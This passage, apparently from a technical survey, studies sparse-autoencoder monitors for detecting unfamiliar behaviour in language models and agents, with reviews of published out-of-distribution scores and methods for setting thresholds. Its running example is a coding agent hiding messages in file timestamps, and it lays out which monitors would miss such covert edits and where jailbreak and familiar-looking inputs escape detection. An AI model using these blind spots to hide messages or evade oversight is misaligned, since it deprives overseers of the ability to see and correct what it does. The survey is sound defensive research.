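The researchers ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and applied publicly available SAEs to the activations. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

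The first regression predicted the size of the error from the activation:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x + c$$

Here $a$ is a learned direction and $c$ is a learned constant. This linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in error size, though it did worse in the first few and last few layers. On Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error much better than the number of active features, the activation's length or the model's loss did. It was also a better predictor than the token's identity, except in the first few layers.

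A second regression predicted the whole error vector, including its direction, and explained between 15% and 72% of the variance. Predictions were worse for wider SAEs and for those with more active features. Engels and colleagues also checked whether the regression was only correcting the length of the Gemma reconstructions, which were about 10% too short. If so, the predicted errors would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

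They then compared SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a smaller SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well as the difference in width grew. So larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

### What the error contains

The second regression splits the error into a linear part, which it predicts from the activation, and a nonlinear part, which is whatever remains. Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources:

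$$x - \hat{x} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense component} + \text{mistakes introduced by the SAE}$$

The dense component is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent, such as noise. The SAE also introduces its own errors, for example by giving a known feature the wrong strength. On their account, the linear part is mostly missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear part is mostly the SAE's own errors.

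Several results support this account. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, widening the SAE reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part about the same size, as expected if extra width supplies missing features without making the SAE more accurate. New SAEs trained on each part did slightly better on the linear part, leaving 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. The features they learned from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability.

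These differences are modest, and the split is only approximate. In tests on artificial activations made from known SAE features, the split recovered the amounts of added noise quite accurately. It did not work as expected on those made from random directions.

If the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error stays constant as SAEs get wider, even a catalogue with no missing features would leave some error. A nonzero residual in a monitor is therefore not by itself a sign of an uncatalogued feature.

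### Comparing the error with the expected error

A fixed cut-off on raw error would mostly flag tokens that the SAE always reconstructs badly. It makes more sense to compare the error with what the probe predicts for that activation:

$$z(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 - (a \cdot x + c)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probe's mistakes on ordinary text.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 4. On a token in a long chemical name, the expected error is 50 and the actual error is 52, so $z$ is 0.5. On a routine file edit, the expected error is 20, but the agent is also hiding a message, which raises the actual error by 16 to 36, so $z$ is 4. A raw cut-off of 45 would flag the chemical name and miss the hidden message, while a cut-off of 3 on $z$ would flag only the hidden message.

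Adjusting the error for the probe's prediction could greatly improve detection. Assume that errors are normally distributed, that a new feature raises the error by one standard deviation, and that the probe's prediction does not change. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a cut-off on the raw error would catch about 9% of such cases. The adjusted score would catch about 31% if the probe explains 70% of the variance in the error, and about 80% if it explains 90%.

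All this is inferred from the regressions and has not been tested as a method. Engels and colleagues did not try to detect unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that unfamiliar text often raises an SAE's error, but its score divides every error by the same number, the median error on the SAE's training data. The score also counts surprising features. A direct test would compare how well raw and adjusted errors detect the same unfamiliar inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

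The adjustment also changes what the score measures. Suppose the catalogue lacks a feature $y$ that is common in ordinary text, always has a strength of 5 when present and is at right angles to everything else. Each time it occurs, it adds 25 to the error. A probe with $a = 5y$ predicts exactly this increase, because $a \cdot 5y = 25$. Engels and colleagues think error size is so predictable for roughly this reason. The adjusted score therefore does not rise when $y$ occurs, although the monitor's description still leaves $y$ out. A feature that never occurred in the probe's training data and lies at right angles to $a$ adds nothing to the prediction, so the whole increase in error counts as surprise.

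A monitor could usefully report both the raw error and the adjusted error. The raw error measures how much of the activation is missing from the description, and the adjusted error indicates whether that amount is unusual. However, the probe is fitted to ordinary text, and a new feature that points along $a$ would raise the probe's prediction and hide part of the error that the feature causes.

### Errors late in a long text

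Position in the text also affects the error. Researchers took SAEs for GPT-2 Small that had been trained on 128-token passages and tested them on 1,024-token passages. The error and the number of active features both rose sharply after the 128th token, especially in the early layers. The norm of the activations hardly changed, so larger activations cannot account for the larger errors.

A coding agent's session can be far longer than the passages used to train an SAE. An error cut-off chosen on short passages might flag nearly everything late in the session, whether or not the agent is doing anything new. Training the SAE on long passages should help. The ordinary text used to predict the error should also include tokens from equally late positions.

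### What the error does to the model's output

The size of a reconstruction error does not determine how much it affects the model's output. One test is to replace an activation with its SAE reconstruction and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. In GPT-2 Small, this replacement changed the probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer, as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

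This 2024 finding seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually damaging. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-ups from the same year that replaced the completely random direction with the direction from one randomly chosen activation to another, and the difference disappeared. This is likely because real activations vary mainly in certain directions, which the rest of the network responds to, while a completely random direction overlaps little with them.

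Missing features would lie in those directions, but so would many other errors. The finding is therefore a reason not to dismiss the residual as random noise, but it doesn't show that a large residual contains something new. Engels and colleagues also found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error harmed Gemma's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the part with more missing features was not much more important to the model.

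### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

Reconstruction error can also fail by staying small when an input is strange. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) studies this failure in autoencoders trained on tabular data and images, not in sparse autoencoders for language models.

Their simplest case is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. With one such direction $v$, of length 1, and data centred on zero, the reconstruction is

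$$\hat{x} = (x \cdot v)\,v$$

If all the training points lie within 3 units of the origin, the point $1000v$ is far from all of them. But its reconstruction is $(1000v \cdot v)\,v = 1000v$, so the error is zero. If PCA keeps more directions, any combination of them also has zero error. A fully trained linear autoencoder learns the same space as PCA, so it has the same weakness.

Networks with ReLU units can behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the training data, moving an input farther out doesn't change which units are on, so the network acts as a linear map there. Sigmoid units largely prevent this because they level off for large inputs, but Bouman and Heskes found that sigmoid autoencoders could still reconstruct points between two groups of training data too well.

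They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. They then searched the plane of these values for areas that contained no training digits but where reconstruction was nearly perfect. Decoding a point from one of these areas gave an image that resembled none of the three digits. The autoencoder reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on its training images was 1.61.

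Bouman and Heskes constructed these images deliberately, so the results show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens by chance. The failure didn't occur in every run and depended on the random seed and the choice of digits. The regions of low error sometimes disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. A detector may therefore do well on its test anomalies and still have regions where it would miss others.

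SAEs have a similar weakness. A known feature far above its usual strength may still leave a small residual, because the decoder only multiplies the same direction by a larger number. The earlier toy case, in which a new feature was an exact mixture of two known ones, shows the same weakness. Someone building a monitor could copy Bouman and Heskes's search by decoding feature strengths that never occur in ordinary use and checking whether the SAE reconstructs the results well.

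### The trade-off in catalogue width

A wider catalogue leaves a smaller residual but can also produce a false description of something new, as the toy catalogue with a third feature illustrated. Allowing more active features has a similar effect.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can reconstruct much of its input without learning the right directions. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active per token. A fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. When they fixed all the feature directions at random and trained only the other parts, the SAE still explained 58%. Letting each direction move a little from its random starting point raised this to 79%.

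These figures show that a wide catalogue can account for much of an activation even when its directions were not chosen to match any concept. They are for ordinary text, to which the encoder had adapted, so they don't measure how well a random catalogue would reconstruct unfamiliar input.

A second experiment used artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known features with an average of 20 present at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in language models. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity, and all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

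With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. An SAE that represented those features perfectly and ignored the rest would explain roughly 55% of the variance. The three SAEs explained about 71%, so some of the features they had not recovered were probably reconstructed from directions that didn't match them. A monitor would give a wrong description of that part of the activation, and there would be no residual to reveal the error.

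In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) labelled the features of TopK SAEs for image classifiers and had a second model judge whether the labels of the strongest features fitted each image. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often than familiar ones, especially in later layers, so the SAEs described many unfamiliar images with concepts that weren't in them. The paper's detector uses the pattern of features, not the reconstruction error, and widening the SAE beyond 1,024 features hardly changed its performance. They did not test the error as a detection score, and it might have responded differently to width.

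A monitor needs many features to describe familiar activations but few enough to leave unfamiliar ones unexplained, so no single SAE width suits both purposes. One untested option is to use a wide SAE for descriptions and a narrower one to measure reconstruction error. Because both tend to fail on the same tokens, the wide SAE's error could also help predict the narrow one's. If the narrow SAE did much worse than predicted, it would probably be missing something that the wide one had learned. But a concept missing from both SAEs could raise both errors, and the comparison would then not reveal it.

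## Unusual numbers and combinations of known features

Even when an SAE reconstructs an activation well, it may return many more features than usual, or features that have never fired together before. A monitor can check for both without knowing what the features mean.

### Stored activation patterns

Researchers tried this on image classifiers before SAEs for language models existed. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which neurons in a layer near the output were on (above zero) for each correctly classified training image. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor compares the image's on/off pattern with those stored for the predicted class and warns if none match. The paper's example is a scooter that the network classifies as a car.

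An exact match is a strict requirement, so the monitor also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ neurons. With 40 neurons and $\gamma = 2$, each stored pattern covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns. The table gives results on ordinary validation images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. (For traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.)

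| Images | γ | Share of images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The network misclassified 1.19% of the digits, so a warning is informative. But raising $\gamma$ also makes the monitor miss more mistakes. By these figures, it flagged about 69% of the misclassified digits at $\gamma = 0$ and only 16% at $\gamma = 2$. The test covered only mistakes on familiar kinds of image, so it didn't measure how well the monitor detects new classes.

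In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead used boxes, which record the range of values that each neuron takes. They report that boxes detected novel inputs effectively and with little computation on common image benchmarks. But a box can miss new combinations of active neurons. If the training activations of two neurons are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, a single box around them accepts $(4, 4)$, although the two neurons were never on together. An on/off monitor rejects $(4, 4)$ but accepts $(40, 0)$, which the box rejects, because it ignores how large an activation is.

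*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) combines the two ideas by using several bits per neuron to record which interval its value falls in. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that this makes near matches harder to define. If four successive intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the second and third differ in two bits, while the first and third differ in only one.

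None of these monitors would work on a whole SAE. The data structure that Cheng and colleagues used to store patterns can handle about 200 neurons, but an SAE has tens of thousands of features. About 60 features are active at a time, so nearly every exact pattern would be new. Later methods therefore reduce the pattern to a score.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a measure of how surprising the active features are. Their energy score for an activation $x$ is

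$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that feature fires. A feature that fires on one example in 1,000 has a weight of $\log 999 = 6.9$, so it adds 13.8 to the score at strength 2. A feature that fires on half the examples has a weight of 0, and more common features have negative weights, so they lower the score when they fire.

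The weights have a simple justification. Suppose that each feature is either on ($b_i = 1$) or off ($b_i = 0$) and that features fire independently. The negative log probability of a whole pattern is then

$$-\log P(b) = -\sum_i \log(1 - p_i) + \sum_i b_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum is the same for every input. The second is the feature term of the energy score, with on/off values instead of feature strengths. So the score estimates how improbable a pattern is, whereas a stored-pattern monitor only checks whether the pattern has occurred before.

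The assumption that features fire independently is also a weakness. Suppose "file timestamps", "encoding text as numbers" and "avoiding suspicion" each fire on one example in 1,000. At strength 1 each, they add a total of 20.7 to the score, whether they fire together every day or have never fired together before.

A feature that never fired on the training examples has $p_i = 0$ and an infinite weight, so a monitor needs a minimum value for $p_i$. A minimum of one in a million gives a weight of 13.8.

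Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small language model trained on simple children's stories. The stories contain almost no typos, so misspelt words are new to the model. When every word had a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more distinct features over a passage. With typos in half the words, the mean energy rose from 527.9 to 568.7.

Going by these numbers, the residual hardly matters. The error divided by its median should be about 1 on typical text, so if the calculation followed the formula, the feature term accounted for nearly all of the 527.9. The energy score may be little more than a weighted count of features.

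The score also rises for harmless text. Shakespeare averaged 600.4, more than stories with typos in half the words, and modern poetry averaged 558.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80% of words raised the mean from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores with and without typos overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

Even so, energy distinguished clean stories from misspelt ones better than two standard scores, Mahalanobis distance and entropy (a measure of uncertainty).

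| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The correlation between energy and the Mahalanobis distance was only −0.07 with typos in 20% of words, but 0.66 with typos in 80%. The two scores seem to respond to different signs of a slight shift but mostly the same signs of a large one, so combining them might help detect slight shifts.

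SAEs trained from different random seeds also gave nearly identical energy distributions, which is encouraging because such SAEs can learn quite different features. The score doesn't depend on an SAE having learned any particular feature.

### Jailbreaks and the choice of features

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreak prompts and examined its SAE features at the last token of each prompt. Of 100 jailbreak-linked features, an average of 10.2 were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in failed ones.

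They chose those 100 features from 65,536 for having the strongest correlations with success, so some gap was bound to appear. By a rough calculation, if all 65,536 features were independent, had nothing to do with success and each fired on about 8% of prompts, the 100 most correlated would still show a gap of about 2. The actual gap is 4.9, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it. The total number of active features was also higher in successful jailbreaks, and that comparison involves no selection.

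The difference is too small for a reliable alarm. A detector that used only the number of extra active features correctly classified 68.0% of failed jailbreaks and 67.4% of successful ones. Since both groups were jailbreak attempts, the result doesn't show how well the count would separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests. Choosing the features also required thousands of labelled jailbreaks.

### Counting active features

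Counting the active features is simpler. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) counted them for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B on 70,000 short sequences each of English, code and random tokens.

| Input | GPT-2 mean | GPT-2 standard deviation | GPT-2 maximum | Gemma mean | Gemma standard deviation | Gemma maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
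| English | 52.0 | 17.7 | 165 | 60.3 | 16.5 | 237 |
| Code | 60.0 | 19.3 | 203 | 64.3 | 22.6 | 382 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 23.6 | 419 | 78.3 | 93.7 | 3,840 |

In GPT-2, random tokens shifted the whole distribution of active feature counts upwards. In Gemma, the mean rose less, and the standard deviation became larger than the mean because a few inputs activated hundreds or thousands of features while most had fairly ordinary counts.

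Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest that larger models learn a sharper set of features, but their experiment can't show that size causes the difference. The two models also had different SAEs, with 24,576 features for GPT-2 and 16,384 for Gemma, at different layers. A few unusual tokens might account for Gemma's extreme counts, since a random sequence can contain special markers that ordinary text never has in the middle. (A figure caption in the paper describes Gemma's counts as lower on code than on English, but the paper's own numbers have them slightly higher.)

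They propose an alarm for counts above 500, which they expect to catch all of these breakdowns with almost no false alarms on natural text. It would have caused no false alarms on their English or code, but it would have missed nearly all the random input. GPT-2's counts never reached 500. For Gemma, at most 4.7% of the random inputs can have exceeded 500, by Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution with a given mean and standard deviation can lie far above the mean. Using the highest count over a long passage would catch more of the random input.

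A lower threshold helps only a little. If the counts were normally distributed, GPT-2's counts would separate random tokens from English with an AUROC of about 0.82, and code from English with an AUROC of about 0.62. Gemma's would be about 0.56 for code, which is close to chance. Random tokens are about as far from ordinary text as an input can be, so the count would probably do worse at detecting an agent that writes normal code for an unusual purpose.

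TopK SAEs fix the number of active features in advance, so a monitor can't use that number as a signal. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs with an L1 penalty for this reason. A monitor could instead count the encoder's positive values before the TopK cut, but training doesn't push the discarded values towards zero, so that count may not mean much.

Even with a TopK SAE, a monitor can check which features fire. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal collected the features that appeared among the 64 strongest on a sample of English. They then measured how often new English text activated a feature outside that pool.

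| Size of the English sample | GPT-2, new text with an unseen feature | Gemma, new text with an unseen feature |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 32.9% | 10.0% |
| 200,000 tokens | 1.2% | 0.4% |

These figures are, in effect, false-alarm rates for a monitor that flags any feature it has no record of. They fall quickly as the sample grows, but at 0.4% the monitor would still raise thousands of false alarms a day for an agent that processes a million tokens a day. On random tokens the share was about 12% for GPT-2 and 9% for Gemma. The paper lists smaller pools for those runs, so their results may not be directly comparable with the others.

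### Comparing features with a class average

A count stays the same if one feature replaces another. Karmacharya and colleagues instead compare the whole list of feature strengths, called a code, with the average code of the class that an image classifier predicts. They train a TopK SAE at each of several layers and average the codes of each class's training images. A new image's score is its mean cosine similarity over the set of layers $L$:

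$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l \rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l} \rVert}$$

where $z_l$ is the image's code at layer $l$ and $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ is the average code of the predicted class $\hat{c}$. The method, called SAID, rejects the image if $S(x)$ is below a threshold.

On a vision transformer trained to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4 (on a scale of 0 to 100) over eight sets of images from outside those classes. The best of seven other methods, the Mahalanobis distance, had 89.4. Most of the three-point lead came from images unlike ordinary photographs of objects. The lead averaged 5.3 points on textures, handwritten digits, clothing and chest scans, and 0.8 on the four sets of more ordinary photographs.

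SAID did much worse on SSB-Hard, a set of unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. Its AUROC was 72.6, the same as a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, and it accepted 83.8% of the unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID averaged 89.6, compared with 89.3 for the best alternative. But its score on SSB-Hard with that network was only 64.3, well below the maximum logit's 72.5.

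Using several layers improved AUROC on every dataset compared with using the last layer alone. Early layers worked best for textures and corrupted images, and the last layer for one of the sets of unfamiliar objects. A monitor that reads a single layer may therefore miss some kinds of unknown input. (On misspelt stories, by contrast, energy scores from different layers nearly always agreed about which passages to flag.)

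In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (CVPR 2026) examined how unknown images fit the predicted class. They applied a TopK SAE to a vision transformer's summary of each image and defined a class's core features as those strongest on average for that class. Unknown images activated the core features of the predicted class but hardly any from other classes, which helps explain why the classifier chose that class. However, the core features were weaker and more even in strength than on real members of the class.

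Their score uses only the evenness. It divides the strengths of the core features by their total, giving a profile $P$ for the image and $Q$ for the class average, and then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If the class profile is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, an image with the flatter profile $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ scores 0.17. An image with every core feature at half its usual strength scores 0, because dividing by the total removes the difference. The score therefore discards one of the two signs of novelty that Oh and colleagues found.

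With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, the method accepted 41.0% of unknown images across five datasets, and the best alternative accepted 43.4%. The method's AUROC was slightly lower, at 87.3 against 87.6. SSB-Hard was again the hardest dataset, with an AUROC of 72.2 and 82.4% of unknown images accepted. On Swin, another type of vision transformer, the best alternative did better on both measures. SAID averaged an AUROC of 88.9 and accepted 38.8% of unknown images on the same five datasets, so it seems to have a small advantage, perhaps from its extra layers.

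Adding a feature outside the core set changes the cosine but not the divergence. Suppose the class average is $(4, 3, 0)$, the first two features are its core features, and an image has the code $(4, 3, 5)$. The cosine falls from 1 to 0.71, but the divergence remains 0 because the profile of the core features is unchanged. SAID's cosine is therefore the better choice for monitoring an agent that does something new while carrying out a familiar task.

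*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) presents a related method for images. The method alters the features most associated with the predicted class and measures how much that class's logit changes. This tests whether the usual concepts support the prediction, which can't be determined from the strengths of those concepts alone.

All these image methods need a predicted class. For a language model, the nearest substitute may be the kind of task it is supposed to do.

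### Transitions between layers

Many companies deploy a language model for one job, such as answering billing questions, and want to know when a conversation goes off topic. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built a monitor that uses SAE features from ten layers to assign each token to one of seven business topics. It has no "unknown" label, so it would assign a poem to a topic such as legal or healthcare. It kept its accuracy fairly well when the researchers inserted off-topic remarks, but it could not label the remarks themselves correctly.

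Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, instead model only the permitted subject and reject whatever fits it poorly. They record which features in one layer tend to accompany which features in the next:

1. Run a text through Gemma 2 and an SAE at each layer, and average each feature's strength over all the tokens.
2. Drop features that are common in text of every kind, and keep the 10 strongest remaining features at each layer.
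3. On permitted texts, count how often feature $i$ at one layer appears with feature $j$ at the next. Call this $C(i, j)$, and let $N(i)$ be its sum over all $j$.
4. Estimate the probability of each transition as

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i, j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D}$$

5. Score a new text by the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over all 100 pairs at each step between layers, and then over all the steps.

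$D$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ gives pairs that never occurred a nonzero probability. If $\alpha = 1$, $D = 16{,}384$ and $N(i) = 10{,}000$, a pair that occurred 900 times contributes 3.4 to the average, and a pair that never occurred contributes 10.2.

The links between layers carry information that the separate features lack. In a simpler version that only recorded what had occurred in permitted texts, single features gave an average AUROC of 0.84 and pairs in adjacent layers gave 0.92. Adding a third feature did not help, as sequences of three gave 0.91.

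Shaheen and Mendelson tested the full method against a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on permitted text. The table gives AUROC for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

| Permitted texts | Texts to reject | Layer transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
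| One news topic | Three other news topics | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Five kinds of assistant request | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests of other kinds | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The method did much better on news topics and worse on texts of a very different type, although one would expect those to be easier. At the threshold that accepts 95% of permitted texts, it accepted 62% of the film reviews, whereas the likelihood ratio accepted less than 1%. The method's advantage is that it doesn't require fine-tuning a second copy of the model.

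The weak result on CLINC150 matters for general-purpose agents because a coding agent's ordinary work may be at least as varied as the requests in that dataset. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the 150 kinds of request share many of the same features, so almost any transition can look permitted. The larger Gemma did better, at 0.836, but was still far from reliable.

Some of the failures on news were reasonable. When business was the permitted topic, the technology articles that the detector scored as most ordinary were mostly about company earnings, such as a story about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss. These count as errors under the dataset's labels, but a person might well have called them business news.

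### Which unknown inputs each score can detect

A monitor might not recognise the timestamp agent because the monitor lacks the relevant direction, the relevant feature has no label, known features appear in a new combination, or the activations look ordinary. The table lists what each score could be expected to detect, based on how it works. Nobody has tested the scores on these four cases side by side.

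| Score | Missing direction | Unlabelled feature | New combination | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored on/off patterns | If it switches monitored neurons | If monitored | Yes | No |
| Energy score | Partly, through the residual and false readings | Yes, if the feature is rare | Only if its features are rare | No |
| Feature count | If it causes many false readings | Hardly | Only if the list is unusually long | No |
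| SAID | If false readings change the code | Yes, if strong | If it differs from the class average | No |
| Core-feature profile | If false readings change the core features | No | Only among core features | No |
| Layer transitions | If false readings reach the top 10 | If it reaches the top 10 | Yes, for pairs in adjacent layers | Only if the links between layers are unusual |

Except for the energy score, every SAE method here uses only the features that fire, so a missing direction can affect these methods only by causing false readings. The residual can reveal what they miss, which is a good reason to report it separately instead of dividing it by its median and adding it to a much larger feature term.

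The energy score and the feature count differ most when a rare unlabelled feature fires. If feature 31,407 previously fired on one example in 100,000 and now fires at strength 5, it adds 58 to the energy score but only one to a count of about 60.

New combinations are harder to monitor because harmless ones are common. An SAE with 16,384 features at each layer has 268 million possible pairs between two adjacent layers. If only the 10 strongest features per layer are counted, 30,000 training texts supply at most 3 million pairs, many of them repeats, so an unseen pair is weak evidence on its own. If the timestamp agent's three features were all among the 10 strongest at both layers, they would form 6 new pairs out of 100 at that step between layers. Using the contributions from the earlier example, these pairs would raise the step's average by about 0.4. Averaging strengths over a long text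 might also keep the features out of the top 10.

None of the scores would flag an agent that changes one timestamp an hour if each change looks like a routine edit at every layer. Shaheen and Mendelson's transition model could be adapted to count which features follow one another from action to action instead of from layer to layer. A long run of timestamp edits might then look improbable even though each edit is ordinary.

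## Setting the threshold for rejection

A rejection score needs a threshold before it can produce alarms. A developer can measure a threshold's false-alarm rate by collecting ordinary conversations and counting how many it would flag. The miss rate remains unknown because measuring it would require a sample of behaviour that nobody has foreseen.

Suppose an SAE's reconstruction errors on routine file edits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A threshold of 9.9 flags 1% of those edits. The same threshold catches 91% of cases of a new behaviour if its errors are spread evenly from 9 to 19, but only 1% if they are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The developer can't tell from the data on routine edits which situation applies, because those data are the same in both.

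### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues framed this problem as a question of learning theory. A learner must produce a detector from known examples alone. A situation is a pair of distributions, one for known inputs and one for unknown inputs. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in each of them as the number of known examples grows.

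"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs in every situation. If the distributions of known and unknown inputs overlap, the same input can come from either. The best answer for that input then depends on how common unknown inputs are, and known examples contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, so the difficulty goes beyond choosing a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that allowing every possible detector doesn't help either, because any finite set of known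 examples fits infinitely many situations.

A detector can learn to recognize unknown inputs when something limits where they can be. For example, if they always lie more than a fixed distance from known inputs, the detector can accept everything within that distance of a known example and reject the rest. With enough examples, it will make few mistakes. Garov and Chaudhuri also get positive results without such a gap if one of the two distributions is smooth enough.

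A monitor's designer can't guarantee such a gap, since an agent that hides messages in timestamps may produce activations very close to those of a routine edit. The theorems concern guarantees across whole sets of situations. They rule out a method that works for all unknown inputs, but a detector can still work well on many of them. Fang and colleagues advise designing different algorithms for different settings.

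### From a quantile to a conformal p-value

The usual way to set a threshold, the quantile rule, is to score a calibration set of known inputs and choose the threshold so that the desired share of the scores lies above it. With 100 calibration scores and a target of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score, since one score in 100 exceeds it.

This rule rejects slightly too many known inputs. When a new known input's score is ranked with the 100 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, and it exceeds the threshold if it comes first or second. The chance of that is 2/101, nearly twice the 1% target. With 1,000 calibration scores, the same rule gives a chance of 1.1%.

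Conformal prediction corrects for this by counting the new input as part of the ranking. If the calibration scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the new input has score $s$, its conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores at least as high as $s$. The monitor rejects the input if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate. With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it rejects an input when at most nine calibration scores are as high, which means that the input ranks among the top 10 of 1,000. A known input does so with a probability of exactly 1% if there are no ties, and of at most 1% if there are.

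The argument works for any distribution of scores, provided the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but last year's conversations and today's usually aren't, because people now use the model differently. The scoring method must also be fixed before calibration, or the calibration scores will be unusually low for reasons that don't apply to new inputs.

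The guarantee covers only known inputs. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the input has a 1% chance of being known. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but at a threshold of 0.01 it would catch only 1% of unknown inputs. The guarantee also does not cover recall on inputs that somebody has chosen to look familiar.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *ConformalGuard*, using language models that screen emails for phishing and spam. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 4.0% using a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data and 0.8% using the conformal threshold. The conformal threshold also reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%.

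Coarse scores caused much of the difficulty in setting a threshold. When asked for a probability of phishing, Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. For GPT-4o, one threshold gave 0.1% false alarms and 56% recall, and the next gave 1.5% and 89%. A target of 1% falls between them, so the conformal rule selected the first. Averaging three runs produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Some novelty scores are even coarser. For example, a score that records only whether an input activates any feature that never fired on ordinary text has two values, so its false-alarm rate can't be adjusted without changing the score.

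### How many calibration examples a low rate requires

With $n$ calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which occurs when the new input scores higher than all of them. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the monitor cannot raise an alarm at that level, however strange the input.
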